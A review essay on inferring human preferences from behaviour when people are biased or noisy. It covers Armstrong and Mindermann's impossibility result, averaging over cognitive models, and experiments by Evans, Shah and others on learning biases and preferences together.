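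The near-twin with opposite preferences is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the two sign changes make its program ten bits longer. A simplicity prior would then favour the right decomposition by about a thousand to one, but that advantage would come from the programming language rather than from anything about the person. In a language with a shorter instruction for "minimise" than for "maximise", the advantage could shrink or reverse.

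### Ruling out strange cognitive models

One could exclude the timetable and the perfect minimiser because neither is a plausible model of a person. Behaviour would then be informative about preferences again.

For example, suppose we allow only two cognitive models of the canteen worker. One is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, in which she picks the option worth 1 unit more to her 73% of the time. The other is its reverse, in which she picks the worse option 73% of the time. After hundreds of lunches, 73% of them soup, two explanations remain. Either she prefers soup and usually picks it, or she prefers salad and usually doesn't pick it. Both fit the data equally well, so their relative probability never changes. If soup and salad were equally likely to be her favourite at the start, and we gave the reversed model a prior probability of 1%, the probability that she prefers soup settles at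 99%. If we gave the reversed model a prior of 50%, the probability that she prefers soup stays at 50%, however many lunches we observe.

A small assumption about people therefore makes a large difference, and observing more lunches can't provide it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one about the reward function or the cognitive model that we can't deduce from observations. They compare the need for one to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Restricting the set of cognitive models is also a normative assumption, even if it looks like a modelling choice. For example, Evans and colleagues considered no agents that aim for the worst outcome, which is equivalent to giving the reversed model a probability of zero.

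The assumption can still be a good one. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to people too, so people must already share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. "Normative" may be a slightly misleading word for some of these assumptions. For example, the claim that people usually prefer what they choose sounds like a fact about human psychology, but we can't check it against someone's choices without already knowing her preferences.

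The number of such assumptions a system would need is less clear. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that a few obvious ones would do. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to reject any reward function under which he had preferred to stab himself. Armstrong replied that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but that many others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Supplying enough information to exclude them all would amount to "hand-crafting" the answer. The reader answered that each test removes a large share of the harmful candidates, so the proportion left might soon be small enough. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns a system with no assumptions.

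Assumptions that seem obvious can also be wrong. Another commenter considered the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. If human actions are making the future worse than random actions would, a system that relied on this assumption would infer that people want the worse future.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think IRL is hopeless. They hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. Shah and colleagues later tried assuming that people are close to Boltzmann-rational. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests a more direct method for an AI system that already understands human concepts, which is to give it a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the reply was that it wouldn't, but that it would probably get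 closer than other approaches.

### What stronger assumptions make possible

Even a very strong assumption leaves something open. Suppose we know that a person follows one particular Boltzmann model, and we know her policy exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this determines her reward function only up to "shaping", however rich the data. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add to the reward for each action

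Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Along any path, each state's Φ is subtracted on the way in and added back on the way out. Only the Φ of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every path from there, so her choices don't change.

Shaping is therefore harmless as long as actions keep the same consequences. But the added term depends on where each action is expected to lead, so if those consequences change, a system that learned a shaped reward function could recommend the wrong actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) follows a practice from econometrics and removes the ambiguity with an explicit normalisation, a condition that only one candidate reward function satisfies.

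When economists use people's choices to infer both their preferences and their departures from rationality, they can still pin down a single distribution of preferences if they relax their models only slightly. With weaker assumptions, they normally get only a set of possible distributions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) criticises its field for failing to cope with this ambiguity. The ambiguity is much milder than in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and probably closer to what someone building a real system would face, since they would never start by allowing every cognitive model.

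Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate such a range for AI agents rather than people. They assume that the agent picks the best action according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure affects their disease. An observer who has seen the treatments and results wants to know which treatment the AI would favour if a second drug held patients' blood pressure fixed. Two possible models of the world fit everything the observer has seen but imply opposite choices. Without any data, the difference between the values the AI assigns to the two treatments could be anything from −1 to 1. The data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, which doesn't rule out either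 treatment. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can rule out some of the agent's options.

A system could also assume more about how a person's values fit together. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the system already knows that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. Much of this knowledge could come from Ben's other values, because people value many things as a means to something else. For example, you can be confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if you have never seen him near one, because you know he cares about his health.

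If that is right, each value a system learns makes some mistakes about the others less likely. The argument assumes that people's values and actions mostly make sense given their beliefs, which rules out a perfect minimiser, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. It leaves open whether a system that has found the right decomposition should help someone act on a value that rests on a false belief, a practical question that de Font-Reaulx raises himself.

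## How do competing cognitive models restrain the inference?

Even if we exclude timetables and perfect minimisers, many sensible cognitive models remain. Someone who eats a doughnut most evenings may love doughnuts, may be giving in to temptation, or may not know that the café next door sells salad. A system that keeps all three explanations needs a way to weigh them against each other.

### Weighing the models

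With several cognitive models, the system works out the probability of each reward function separately under each model, and then takes a weighted average:

P(R | D) = Σₘ P(m | D) × P(R | D, m)

Here D is the recorded behaviour, m is a cognitive model, and P(R | D, m) is the answer the system would give if m were its only model. The weight P(m | D) is the probability of the model itself, given the behaviour:

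P(m | D) ∝ P(m) × P(D | m)

P(m) is the model's prior probability. P(D | m) is its marginal likelihood, the probability it gives the data, averaged over its parameters and rewards. If θ stands for the parameters, such as β, then

P(D | m) = Σ P(D | R, θ, m) × P(R, θ | m)

where the sum runs over every combination of R and θ.

This average penalises flexible models. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible behaviours must sum to 1, so a model that can explain almost anything assigns little probability to what the person actually did.

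Suppose the canteen worker buys soup ten days in a row. A flexible timetable model allows every ten-day sequence of soup and salad and treats them all as equally probable in advance. Only one of the 1,024 possible timetables matches her lunches, so the model's marginal likelihood is 1/1,024. A Boltzmann model with β = 3 assumes that either soup or salad is worth 1 unit more to her, and that the two preferences are equally probable in advance. If she prefers soup, the probability of ten soups in a row is about 0.6. If she prefers salad, it is practically zero. The Boltzmann model's marginal likelihood is the average of the two, about 0.3, which is roughly 300 times that of the timetable model.

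But the penalty depends on what the developer thought probable in advance. A timetable model that included only "soup every day" would have a marginal likelihood of 1 and would score higher than the Boltzmann model. The useless explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument avoid the penalty the same way, because they build in the person's exact policy. Marginal likelihood also can't distinguish the Boltzmann model from its reverse, so the developer still has to assume that people tend to choose what they prefer.

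Researchers often replace the marginal likelihood with a rough approximation, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters. A lower BIC is better. The penalty for extra parameters can change which model is preferred. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted several learning models to people's choices in a repeated-choice task. A Bayesian learner best described most participants by BIC, but a more flexible model called "full" did best by likelihood alone. The result concerns how people learn rather than what they want, and the paper calls for further work to tell Bayesian learners from biased ones.

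### Salad or doughnuts

Here is an invented example. A person prefers either salad or doughnuts, and at the start both are equally probable. On ten evenings she chooses her dinner while standing beside a doughnut shop, and on seven of them she takes doughnuts. Model A says that she is noisily rational. Model B says that doughnuts tempt her when she is near them. The models give these probabilities that she takes a doughnut:

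| | If she prefers salad | If she prefers doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, in any situation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B, beside the shop | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Model B, choosing in advance | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Under Model A, her choices on the ten evenings have a probability of 0.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 0.0000066, if she prefers salad, and 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.0017, if she prefers doughnuts. The second number is 256 times the first, so a system with only Model A would assign a 99.6% probability to her preferring doughnuts. Under Model B, the same choices have a probability of about 0.0022 if she prefers salad and 0.0005 if she prefers doughnuts. A system with only Model B would assign an 82% probability to her preferring salad.

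The marginal likelihoods are 0.00084 for Model A and 0.00135 for Model B. If the two models start out equally probable, Model A ends up with a weight of 38% and Model B with 62%. The averaged probability that she prefers salad is then

0.38 × 0.004 + 0.62 × 0.82 ≈ 0.51

Either model alone would have given a fairly confident answer, but most of that confidence would have come from the model's assumptions. With both, the system can't determine what she prefers, which seems right when the only evidence is ten evenings beside a doughnut shop.

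Suppose she also chooses five dinners in advance, from home, and picks salad for four of them. Under both models, these choices are 64 times more probable if she prefers salad than if she prefers doughnuts, so the averaged probability that she prefers salad rises to about 98.5%. The advance choices also reduce Model A's weight to about 1.4%, because under Model A a person is unlikely to mostly take doughnuts at the shop and mostly order salad from home. A system with only Model A would still assign an 80% probability to her preferring doughnuts.

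More evenings at the shop would be less useful. If she kept taking doughnuts seven times in ten, another ninety evenings would raise the probability that she prefers salad to only about 94%. Even that increase depends on the fixed numbers in the table. With an adjustable noise level, Model A could represent her as preferring doughnuts and taking them 70% of the time. It would then fit any number of evenings exactly as well as Model B, in which she prefers salad but is tempted by doughnuts.

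Model B also assumes that her advance choices show what she really wants. Someone could accept all of its probabilities and still argue that her choices in the evenings show her real preference, and that she orders salad from home because she feels she ought to. In Davey's (2018) interview *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans described someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute offer to party with a friend. Giving in could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. Evans thought that telling the two apart is difficult or even impossible in general. Comparing the two models at least shows that the inferred preference depends on this judgement.

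### Averaging, selecting and waiting for agreement

Suppose an assistant has seen only the ten evenings and has to order dinner for her. It could average the models, select one, or act only when they agree.

Averaging protects against the overconfidence of any single model. *Preference Construction* (2025), which learns from pairwise comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, recommends keeping a probability for every candidate preference instead of picking one, so that a person's biases can't exclude their true preferences. But this isn't enough if there is only one cognitive model. Under Model A alone, salad keeps a probability of only 0.4%, which an assistant would reasonably ignore. Salad becomes a serious possibility again only when we add Model B.

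Averaging takes extra computation because the system has to run every model. The answer also depends on which models are on the list. If the developer adds an exact copy of Model A and gives each of the three models a prior of one third, the probability of salad falls from 51% to 37%, even though there is no new evidence. Treating the copies as one model would fix this. But real models are rarely exact copies, so someone has to judge which ones are similar enough to share a prior.

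Selection keeps only the model with the highest weight. This takes less computation, gives the developer a single explanation to check, and removes models that the data clearly count against. But it also discards the other models when the leading model is only narrowly ahead. With equal priors, selection picks Model B and gives salad a probability of 82%. If the developer had given Model A a prior of 65%, selection would have picked Model A and given salad a probability of 0.4%. The same change of prior would have lowered the averaged probability only from 51% to 38%. Selection is much safer after the five advance choices, when Model B is far ahead.

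An assistant that waits for agreement acts only on conclusions that every model supports. After the ten evenings, Model A favours doughnuts and Model B favours salad, so the assistant would ask her what she wants. This protects her from an assistant that trusts the wrong model, even if the weights are unreliable. But a single bad model can stop the assistant from acting. After the advance choices, Model A still favours doughnuts, so the assistant would still be waiting, although the averaged probability of salad is 98.5%. This will happen more often as more models are added. Developers could stop requiring a model's agreement when its weight falls below, say, 5%, but then they would be relying on the weights again.

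Averaging can also lead an assistant to ask. If the right dinner is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, ordering salad at 51% is worth only about 0.02 on average. Asking a question that revealed her preference would be worthwhile unless the inconvenience to her exceeded about 0.98 on the same scale. The assistant should therefore ask after ten evenings under either rule, but after the advance choices, only the agreement rule would make it keep asking regardless of the inconvenience.

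### A simulated procrastinator

Steinhardt and Evans showed what a second cognitive model can add in a simulation of someone putting off a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Alice has nine days to do the task. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which leaves it unchanged. If she works by the ninth day, she later gets a reward R, minus a tiny amount that increases with each day of delay. Otherwise she gets no reward. The system has to infer R, which represents how much she cares about finishing, from her actions. Alice waits until the ninth day and then works.

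In the "Optimal" model, Alice plans perfectly except for an unknown amount of random noise in her choices. A perfect planner would do the task on the first day or not at all, so each day of waiting suggests that R is too small to justify the work. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows for the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, who divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means steeper discounting.

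A made-up example shows why a hyperbolic discounter might wait. Suppose k = 1, R = 4, the reward arrives two days after she works, and we ignore the tiny penalty for delay. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. She works only on the last day, when waiting would get her nothing, even though she cares about the task four times as much as she minds the work.

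After six days, the system with the Optimal model assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task (that is, to R being smaller than the cost of the work). When she did the task on the last day, its average estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started. It could fit all her choices only by treating them as very noisy, and very noisy choices reveal little about what someone wants. The system with the Possibly Discounting model never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans note that the gap would be bigger with a longer deadline.

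The second model prevented a false conclusion here. This could matter a lot in practice, because an assistant that was confident on day 6 that Alice didn't care might stop reminding her about the paper. But Steinhardt and Evans decided in advance how Alice would behave and included a model that fits this behaviour, so the simulation shows what happens when one of the candidate models is a good explanation.

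Chebolu and Dayan argue that procrastination has diverse causes, and they simulate three broad types of model. In the first, people discount exponentially, so a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. In the second, people discount inconsistently, so their preferences between two dates change as the dates approach. In the third, people wait for interesting tasks to come along. Someone who waits for this reason might not be making a mistake, so a system that could choose only between perfect planning and hyperbolic discounting might misread her.

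There is no standard list of biases to draw on. *What are biases, anyway?* describes attempts to construct toy examples of agents with preferences and biases. There were many ways to do it, and none seemed very universal. A developer who writes a list of biases is therefore already making assumptions about the person.

### Inferring why someone went to the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues tested a longer list of possible agents in a small grid world with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. The system has to infer what someone likes from the route they take and where they end up eating.

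Each candidate agent has five components: what it values, what it believes about the world, how noisy its choices are, how steeply it discounts the future, and its type. One type doesn't discount at all. The other two, "Naive" and "Sophisticated", discount hyperbolically. A Naive agent expects its future self to stick to today's plan, so it takes the shortest path to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and then gives in and buys doughnuts. A Sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in, so it takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

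The mathematics of the two types differs in only one place. For an agent considering an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps from now, the expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the agent's guess about what it will do there. The Naive agent makes this guess as if its future self will discount from today's standpoint, with a delay of d + 1. The Sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, because when it gets there, "now" will be that moment. Each restaurant also has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be very appealing from a few steps away and less so afterwards.

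Evans and colleagues gave every component a uniform prior over a limited range and calculated a probability for each combination on a grid of values. The resulting joint posterior shows how conclusions about one component depend on another. For example, suppose someone walks towards the café but ends up in the doughnut shop. Either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnuts.

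In another case, someone takes the longer route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, choosing partly at random, or hoping to eat noodles, unaware that the shop is closed. She probably likes noodles a lot if she thinks the shop is open, but her route isn't evidence about whether she likes them if she knows it's closed. Making separate best guesses about her beliefs and her preferences would lose this connection between them.

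Evans and colleagues also showed the system three trips by the same person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The system gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A system that could not model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The probability that she preferred the café rose above 0.59 when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices.

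Fifty people were shown the same three trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. This is close to 0.59, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The split was 27 to 23, which is nearly even, and the share of people who choose an answer isn't the same as how confident each person is in it. The result is better evidence against the rule that people most value whatever they choose most often, since participants who followed that rule would have said doughnuts.

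In two further experiments, people rated or wrote explanations of the routes. In one, 120 people had already seen the person go to the café twice and knew that she had accurate beliefs. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. The system's three leading explanations for each route were the same as theirs, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both.

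The marginal likelihood penalizes the temptation explanation because a Naive agent produces the observed route only if its utilities fall within a narrow range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the temptation explanation gives the route a probability of 0.5 over a tenth of the possible utilities and almost zero elsewhere, which averages about 0.05. A false-belief explanation that gives the route a probability of 0.3 over half of the possible utilities, and almost zero elsewhere, averages about 0.15. The false-belief explanation scores three times higher, although its best fit is worse.

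These experiments could not check the inferred preferences against the truth, because the walker was fictional. They show that the system's inferences resemble those of human onlookers, who might all be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority.

### Estimating preferences and limits together

Many human limits come in degrees, such as how far ahead people look and how much they remember. Instead of writing a separate cognitive model for each degree, a developer can treat it as a parameter and estimate it along with the preferences. Two recent papers suggest this can be practical. Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimated how much computation people put into their decisions. Their models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring goals from routes,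 inferring what speakers meant, and predicting chess moves. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More than Irrational*, used fewer than 100 observed steps to accurately estimate how quickly simulated navigators forgot things.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences and several limits on decision-making at once, though their subjects were language models. Each language model played short games in which its interests could conflict with those of a scripted partner or the environment. The prompts included the rule the partner followed and, in most conditions, a persona specifying what the language model should care about.

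In these games, a small contribution to a shared fund might mean that a player cares little about others. It might also mean that the player doesn't look far enough ahead to see the benefits. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate how much weight a player gives to money, equality and the environment, together with five behavioural parameters. Three of these are β, the discount on later rounds, and a tendency to repeat the previous action. The other two appear in the formula for the probability of an action:

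P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε / (number of actions)

P_full is the action's probability if the player considers all remaining rounds, and P_one is its probability if the player looks only one step ahead. ω is how often the player looks only one step ahead, and ε is how often it picks at random.

Abels and colleagues calculate a joint posterior over the preferences and the behavioural parameters, then average over the behavioural parameters. This is equivalent to averaging over a continuous range of cognitive models. The estimated preferences therefore reflect uncertainty about how the player makes decisions.

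The ω in the formula is easy to confuse with the weight an observer gives a cognitive model. An ω of 0.5 means the player looks ahead about half the time, whereas weights of 0.5 on two cognitive models mean the observer doesn't know which one describes the player. More data should usually push those weights towards 0 or 1, but ω could stay at 0.5 however much data the observer sees.

Estimating everything together predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal planning did. The inferred preferences also broadly matched the priorities in the personas, with some differences between games and language models. This comparison is a more direct check on preferences than most studies have, but it isn't conclusive, because a mismatch could mean either that the inference is wrong or that the language model didn't act as instructed. It is unclear how well the method would work for people,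 who have no written instructions about what to value.

### Searching for cognitive models automatically

Researchers usually choose a few cognitive models by hand. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) argues that this is slow and biased towards the kinds of functions that people are used to writing. Several recent systems use language models to suggest candidates instead. For example, *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model propose hypotheses about which restaurants someone likes. The system then estimates how probable the person's actions would be under each hypothesis, and uses this to update the probability of each hypothesis.

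*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of cognitive model. It answers questions about what characters in short scenarios believe or want, starting with the simplest model that could answer the question. If the answer is too uncertain, it tries adding variables such as the character's goal or beliefs, or looks further back in the story. In one scenario, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them, and she then arranges them. The first model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, so the system adds her actions and her goal.

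Using GPT-4o, AutoToM answered 80.93% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o alone. It answered 82.68% correctly when researchers specified the cognitive models by hand, so choosing the model automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses or fails to identify a relevant mental variable.

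But AutoToM doesn't compare cognitive models by marginal likelihood. It scores each one by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for the number of mental variables:

score = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is 0 when the answer is certain and about 0.69 when two answers are equally probable. α sets the size of the penalty.

This scoring rule could be risky for learning preferences. In the doughnut example, Model A's answer has an entropy of about 0.03 and Model B's has about 0.47. Model B's penalty would also be at least as large as Model A's if temptation counts as an extra variable. The rule would therefore favor Model A, and with it the conclusion that she prefers doughnuts, although Model B explains the ten evenings better. Favoring certainty makes more sense on benchmarks where each question has a correct answer that the story is meant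 to reveal. With a real person, a model's answer may have low entropy only because the model leaves out the possibility that she is tempted.

In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) encountered a different problem with selecting by fit when they worked with data from human participants. Their system, DisCo, has a language model write cognitive models as short programs, scores them by BIC, and uses the best ones as examples for the next round. Each run tries 200 candidates. Its Validator rejects programs that break basic rules, for instance by using the choice they are supposed to predict, and its Cleaner removes redundant parameters.

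On a planning task with 548 participants, the programs that DisCo found had an average BIC of about 221 (lower is better), compared with 255 for the better of two standard models. When Kwon and colleagues removed both the Validator and the Cleaner, the average fell to 158 in one condition, but 17.8% of the accepted candidates gave different outputs for the same inputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict. Testing on new participants wouldn't catch a program that uses the choice, because it could use the new participants' choices too.

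Kwon and colleagues also ran an earlier system, GeCCo, which produced a valid final model in only three of five runs on each task. Some of its models used participants' responses to make predictions. Others calculated the likelihood incorrectly, which was possible because GeCCo lets the language model change the code for that calculation. A developer who automates the search for models therefore needs to prevent the search from distorting the scores.

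Even a valid winning model may be only one of several explanations. In another task, 386 people chose repeatedly among three options, and the best option changed every 15 trials. A standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's best program fitted better and explained the differences by how quickly people forget the options they haven't chosen. An assistant that kept only the winning program would treat someone as forgetful when the standard model would describe that person as sensitive to bad outcomes.

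All of these tests with participants measure how well a program predicts choices. Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the programs' parameters were related to anything outside the task. In valid programs for the planning task, a parameter for how much people plan ahead was consistently related to age and IQ. The correlations with IQ in the examples they report were only 0.12 to 0.19, so they modestly support this interpretation of the parameter, and they don't test any claim about what participants wanted.

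*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) first used simulations to check that its Bayesian method could recover preferences the researchers had chosen. It then had people predict the choices of artificial agents with fixed preferences, and compared the method with other accounts of how people make such predictions. Finally, it used human choices and predictions to select one of 526 candidate utility functions. The earlier tests make the method more credible, but they can't confirm that final selection, because nobody had fixed the participants' preferences in advance.

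## Is it better to assume a cognitive model or to learn one from data?

A developer who lists candidate cognitive models can include only the biases she has thought of. She could instead train a neural network to learn from data how a person turns wants into actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

One of their examples is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A system that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again. A system that had learned from data how she plans might allow for her error without anyone having to specify it in advance.

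### Learning how someone plans

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues looked for weak assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, even if she wants different things in each. This excludes some strange explanations, but not the perfect minimiser, who could fail in the same way at every task. They therefore also assume either that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal.

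Their learned cognitive model is a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard method for finding the best behaviour when the rewards are known. On a map of squares, it repeatedly updates each square's value using the reward there and the values of the neighbouring squares, so a reward gradually affects values across the whole map. A value iteration network has roughly this procedure built into its layers, but training can change the details, so the network can learn to plan as a biased person does. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the policy doesn't match the person's behaviour, the system can adjust the network's weights, the rewards, or both.

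Shah and colleagues wrote two algorithms:

- **Algorithm 1** has some tasks with known rewards. It trains the network's weights on those tasks, then keeps the weights fixed and searches for the rewards that best reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks.
- **Algorithm 2** has no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses this to make a first guess at the rewards. Then it adjusts the weights and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

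The near-optimal start in Algorithm 2 is a form of regularisation, because the search begins at an optimal planner and tends to settle on an explanation close to it.

The tests used simulated people who moved around 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that had positive or negative rewards. Their moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues modeled five biases. Two were the Naive and Sophisticated forms of hyperbolic discounting that Evans and colleagues had used. Myopic planners looked only a few steps ahead. Overconfident planners overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, so they took short routes past dangerous squares, while underconfident planners took long detours. Shah and colleagues also included an optimal planner and a noisy version of all six planners that chose moves by the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

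The system received 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the other 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and inferred rewards without adapting it to the demonstrator. They scored each method by having an agent plan optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring the true reward it earned as a percentage of the maximum. The last column below gives their averages, and the other two are calculated from their results for each demonstrator.

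| Cognitive model | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learned, some rewards known (Algorithm 1) | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learned, near-optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learned, no near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

Both learning algorithms did better on average than assuming either optimality or Boltzmann rationality, but most of the gain seems to come from modeling the noise correctly. When there was no noise, assuming optimality did as well as learning, even though five of the six demonstrators weren't optimal. But it scored only 8.5% when an otherwise unbiased demonstrator chose noisily. Assuming Boltzmann rationality had the opposite problem to a lesser degree, doing worse when demonstrators chose without noise.

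The best evidence that the network learned a bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Algorithm 1 scored 98.5% for the Naive discounter and 98.8% for the Sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption. Without known rewards, Algorithm 2 scored 75.8% and 77.0%, which is no real improvement over the Boltzmann assumption.

The scoring is also lenient. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming the demonstrator is optimal often works because a demonstrator without noise eventually reaches the best square. If a system identifies this square, an agent sent to stand on it will score well even if the system is wrong about the other six.

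### Good predictions from useless rewards

The failure in the last row of the table is the most informative result about misattribution. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each version predicted the demonstrator's moves on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator. "Together" means that the system adjusted the weights and rewards at the same time, and "in turn" means that it alternated between them.

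| Version | Moves predicted on new maps | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Together, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Together, no near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| In turn, near-optimal start | 62.8% | 86.2% |
| In turn, no near-optimal start | 63.0% | −4.2% |

The version with the best predictions inferred almost useless rewards, and its predictions were also the best for each of the other eleven demonstrators. When the system adjusted weights and rewards in turn, the near-optimal start made almost no difference to the predictions, but without it the agent earned slightly less than zero. A developer comparing these versions only on held-out predictions would have had no reason to keep the near-optimal start, and in one case would have had a good reason to drop it.

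This can happen because training only requires the network and the rewards to produce the right moves together. If the network had learned to seek low numbers, the rewards could have the wrong sign, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's near-twin, and the pair would still predict correctly after the walls moved. The error matters only when someone gives the inferred rewards to an ordinary planner, which is what an assistant would do to help.

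Reversed signs are probably not the whole explanation. An agent planning with exactly reversed rewards would head for the worst squares and score far below zero. A score near zero suggests a more jumbled encoding of the rewards, which the network had learned to decode but an ordinary planner could not use.

This is misattribution, and we can see it because the true rewards in the experiment were known. Statistical overfitting isn't the cause, since this version made better predictions on new maps than any other. With a real person, the true rewards would be unknown, and the developer would have only the column of predictions.

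Oddly, adjusting weights and rewards together without the near-optimal start scored 2.6%, with the same margin of error, for all twelve demonstrators. Shah and colleagues don't explain why such different demonstrators would lead to identical scores, so the exact figure may not mean much. But the alternating version's scores varied from −8.7% to −0.8%, and its rewards were no more useful.

### The cost of an approximate planner

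A neural network only approximates planning. To measure the effect of this approximation, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, a smoothed form of value iteration that still let them adjust the rewards step by step. For the optimal demonstrator, planning with the inferred rewards then achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward.

They compare this with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. The second figure seems to be a mistake. In their full results, the version that adjusts weights and rewards in turn scored 86.2%, while Algorithm 2, which adjusts them together, scored 88.5%. With either figure, the approximation lowers the score by about ten points.

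Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning. Their results support that for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged 96% without modeling biases. With noisy demonstrators it averaged only 48%, so its overall average was 71.9%, well below both algorithms. An approximate planner that had adapted to the noise did better than an exact one that hadn't. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten them all, but the paper doesn't include one.

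The exact planner is a second case where prediction accuracy did not match reward. It predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps, not much better than guessing among the five available actions. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but this can't fully explain the low score, since the other versions faced the same difficulty.

All of this evidence comes from simulated demonstrators who each had one fixed bias. Shah et al. point out that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. They recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Some later work follows that advice. For example, Jacob et al. and Zhu et al. fix the general form of the planner and estimate only how much a person computes or forgets.

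### Starting a network from a psychological theory

To predict human choices, researchers have also trained networks to imitate a cognitive model before training them on real data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues did this for choices between gambles in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). One such choice is between nothing and a 50/50 chance of winning or losing $100. Most people prefer nothing, although the two options are worth the same on average.

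Their cognitive model was BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. According to BEAST, a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, and e is random noise. ST stands for a set of mental shortcuts, including assuming the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, focusing mainly on whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and trying to avoid immediate regret.

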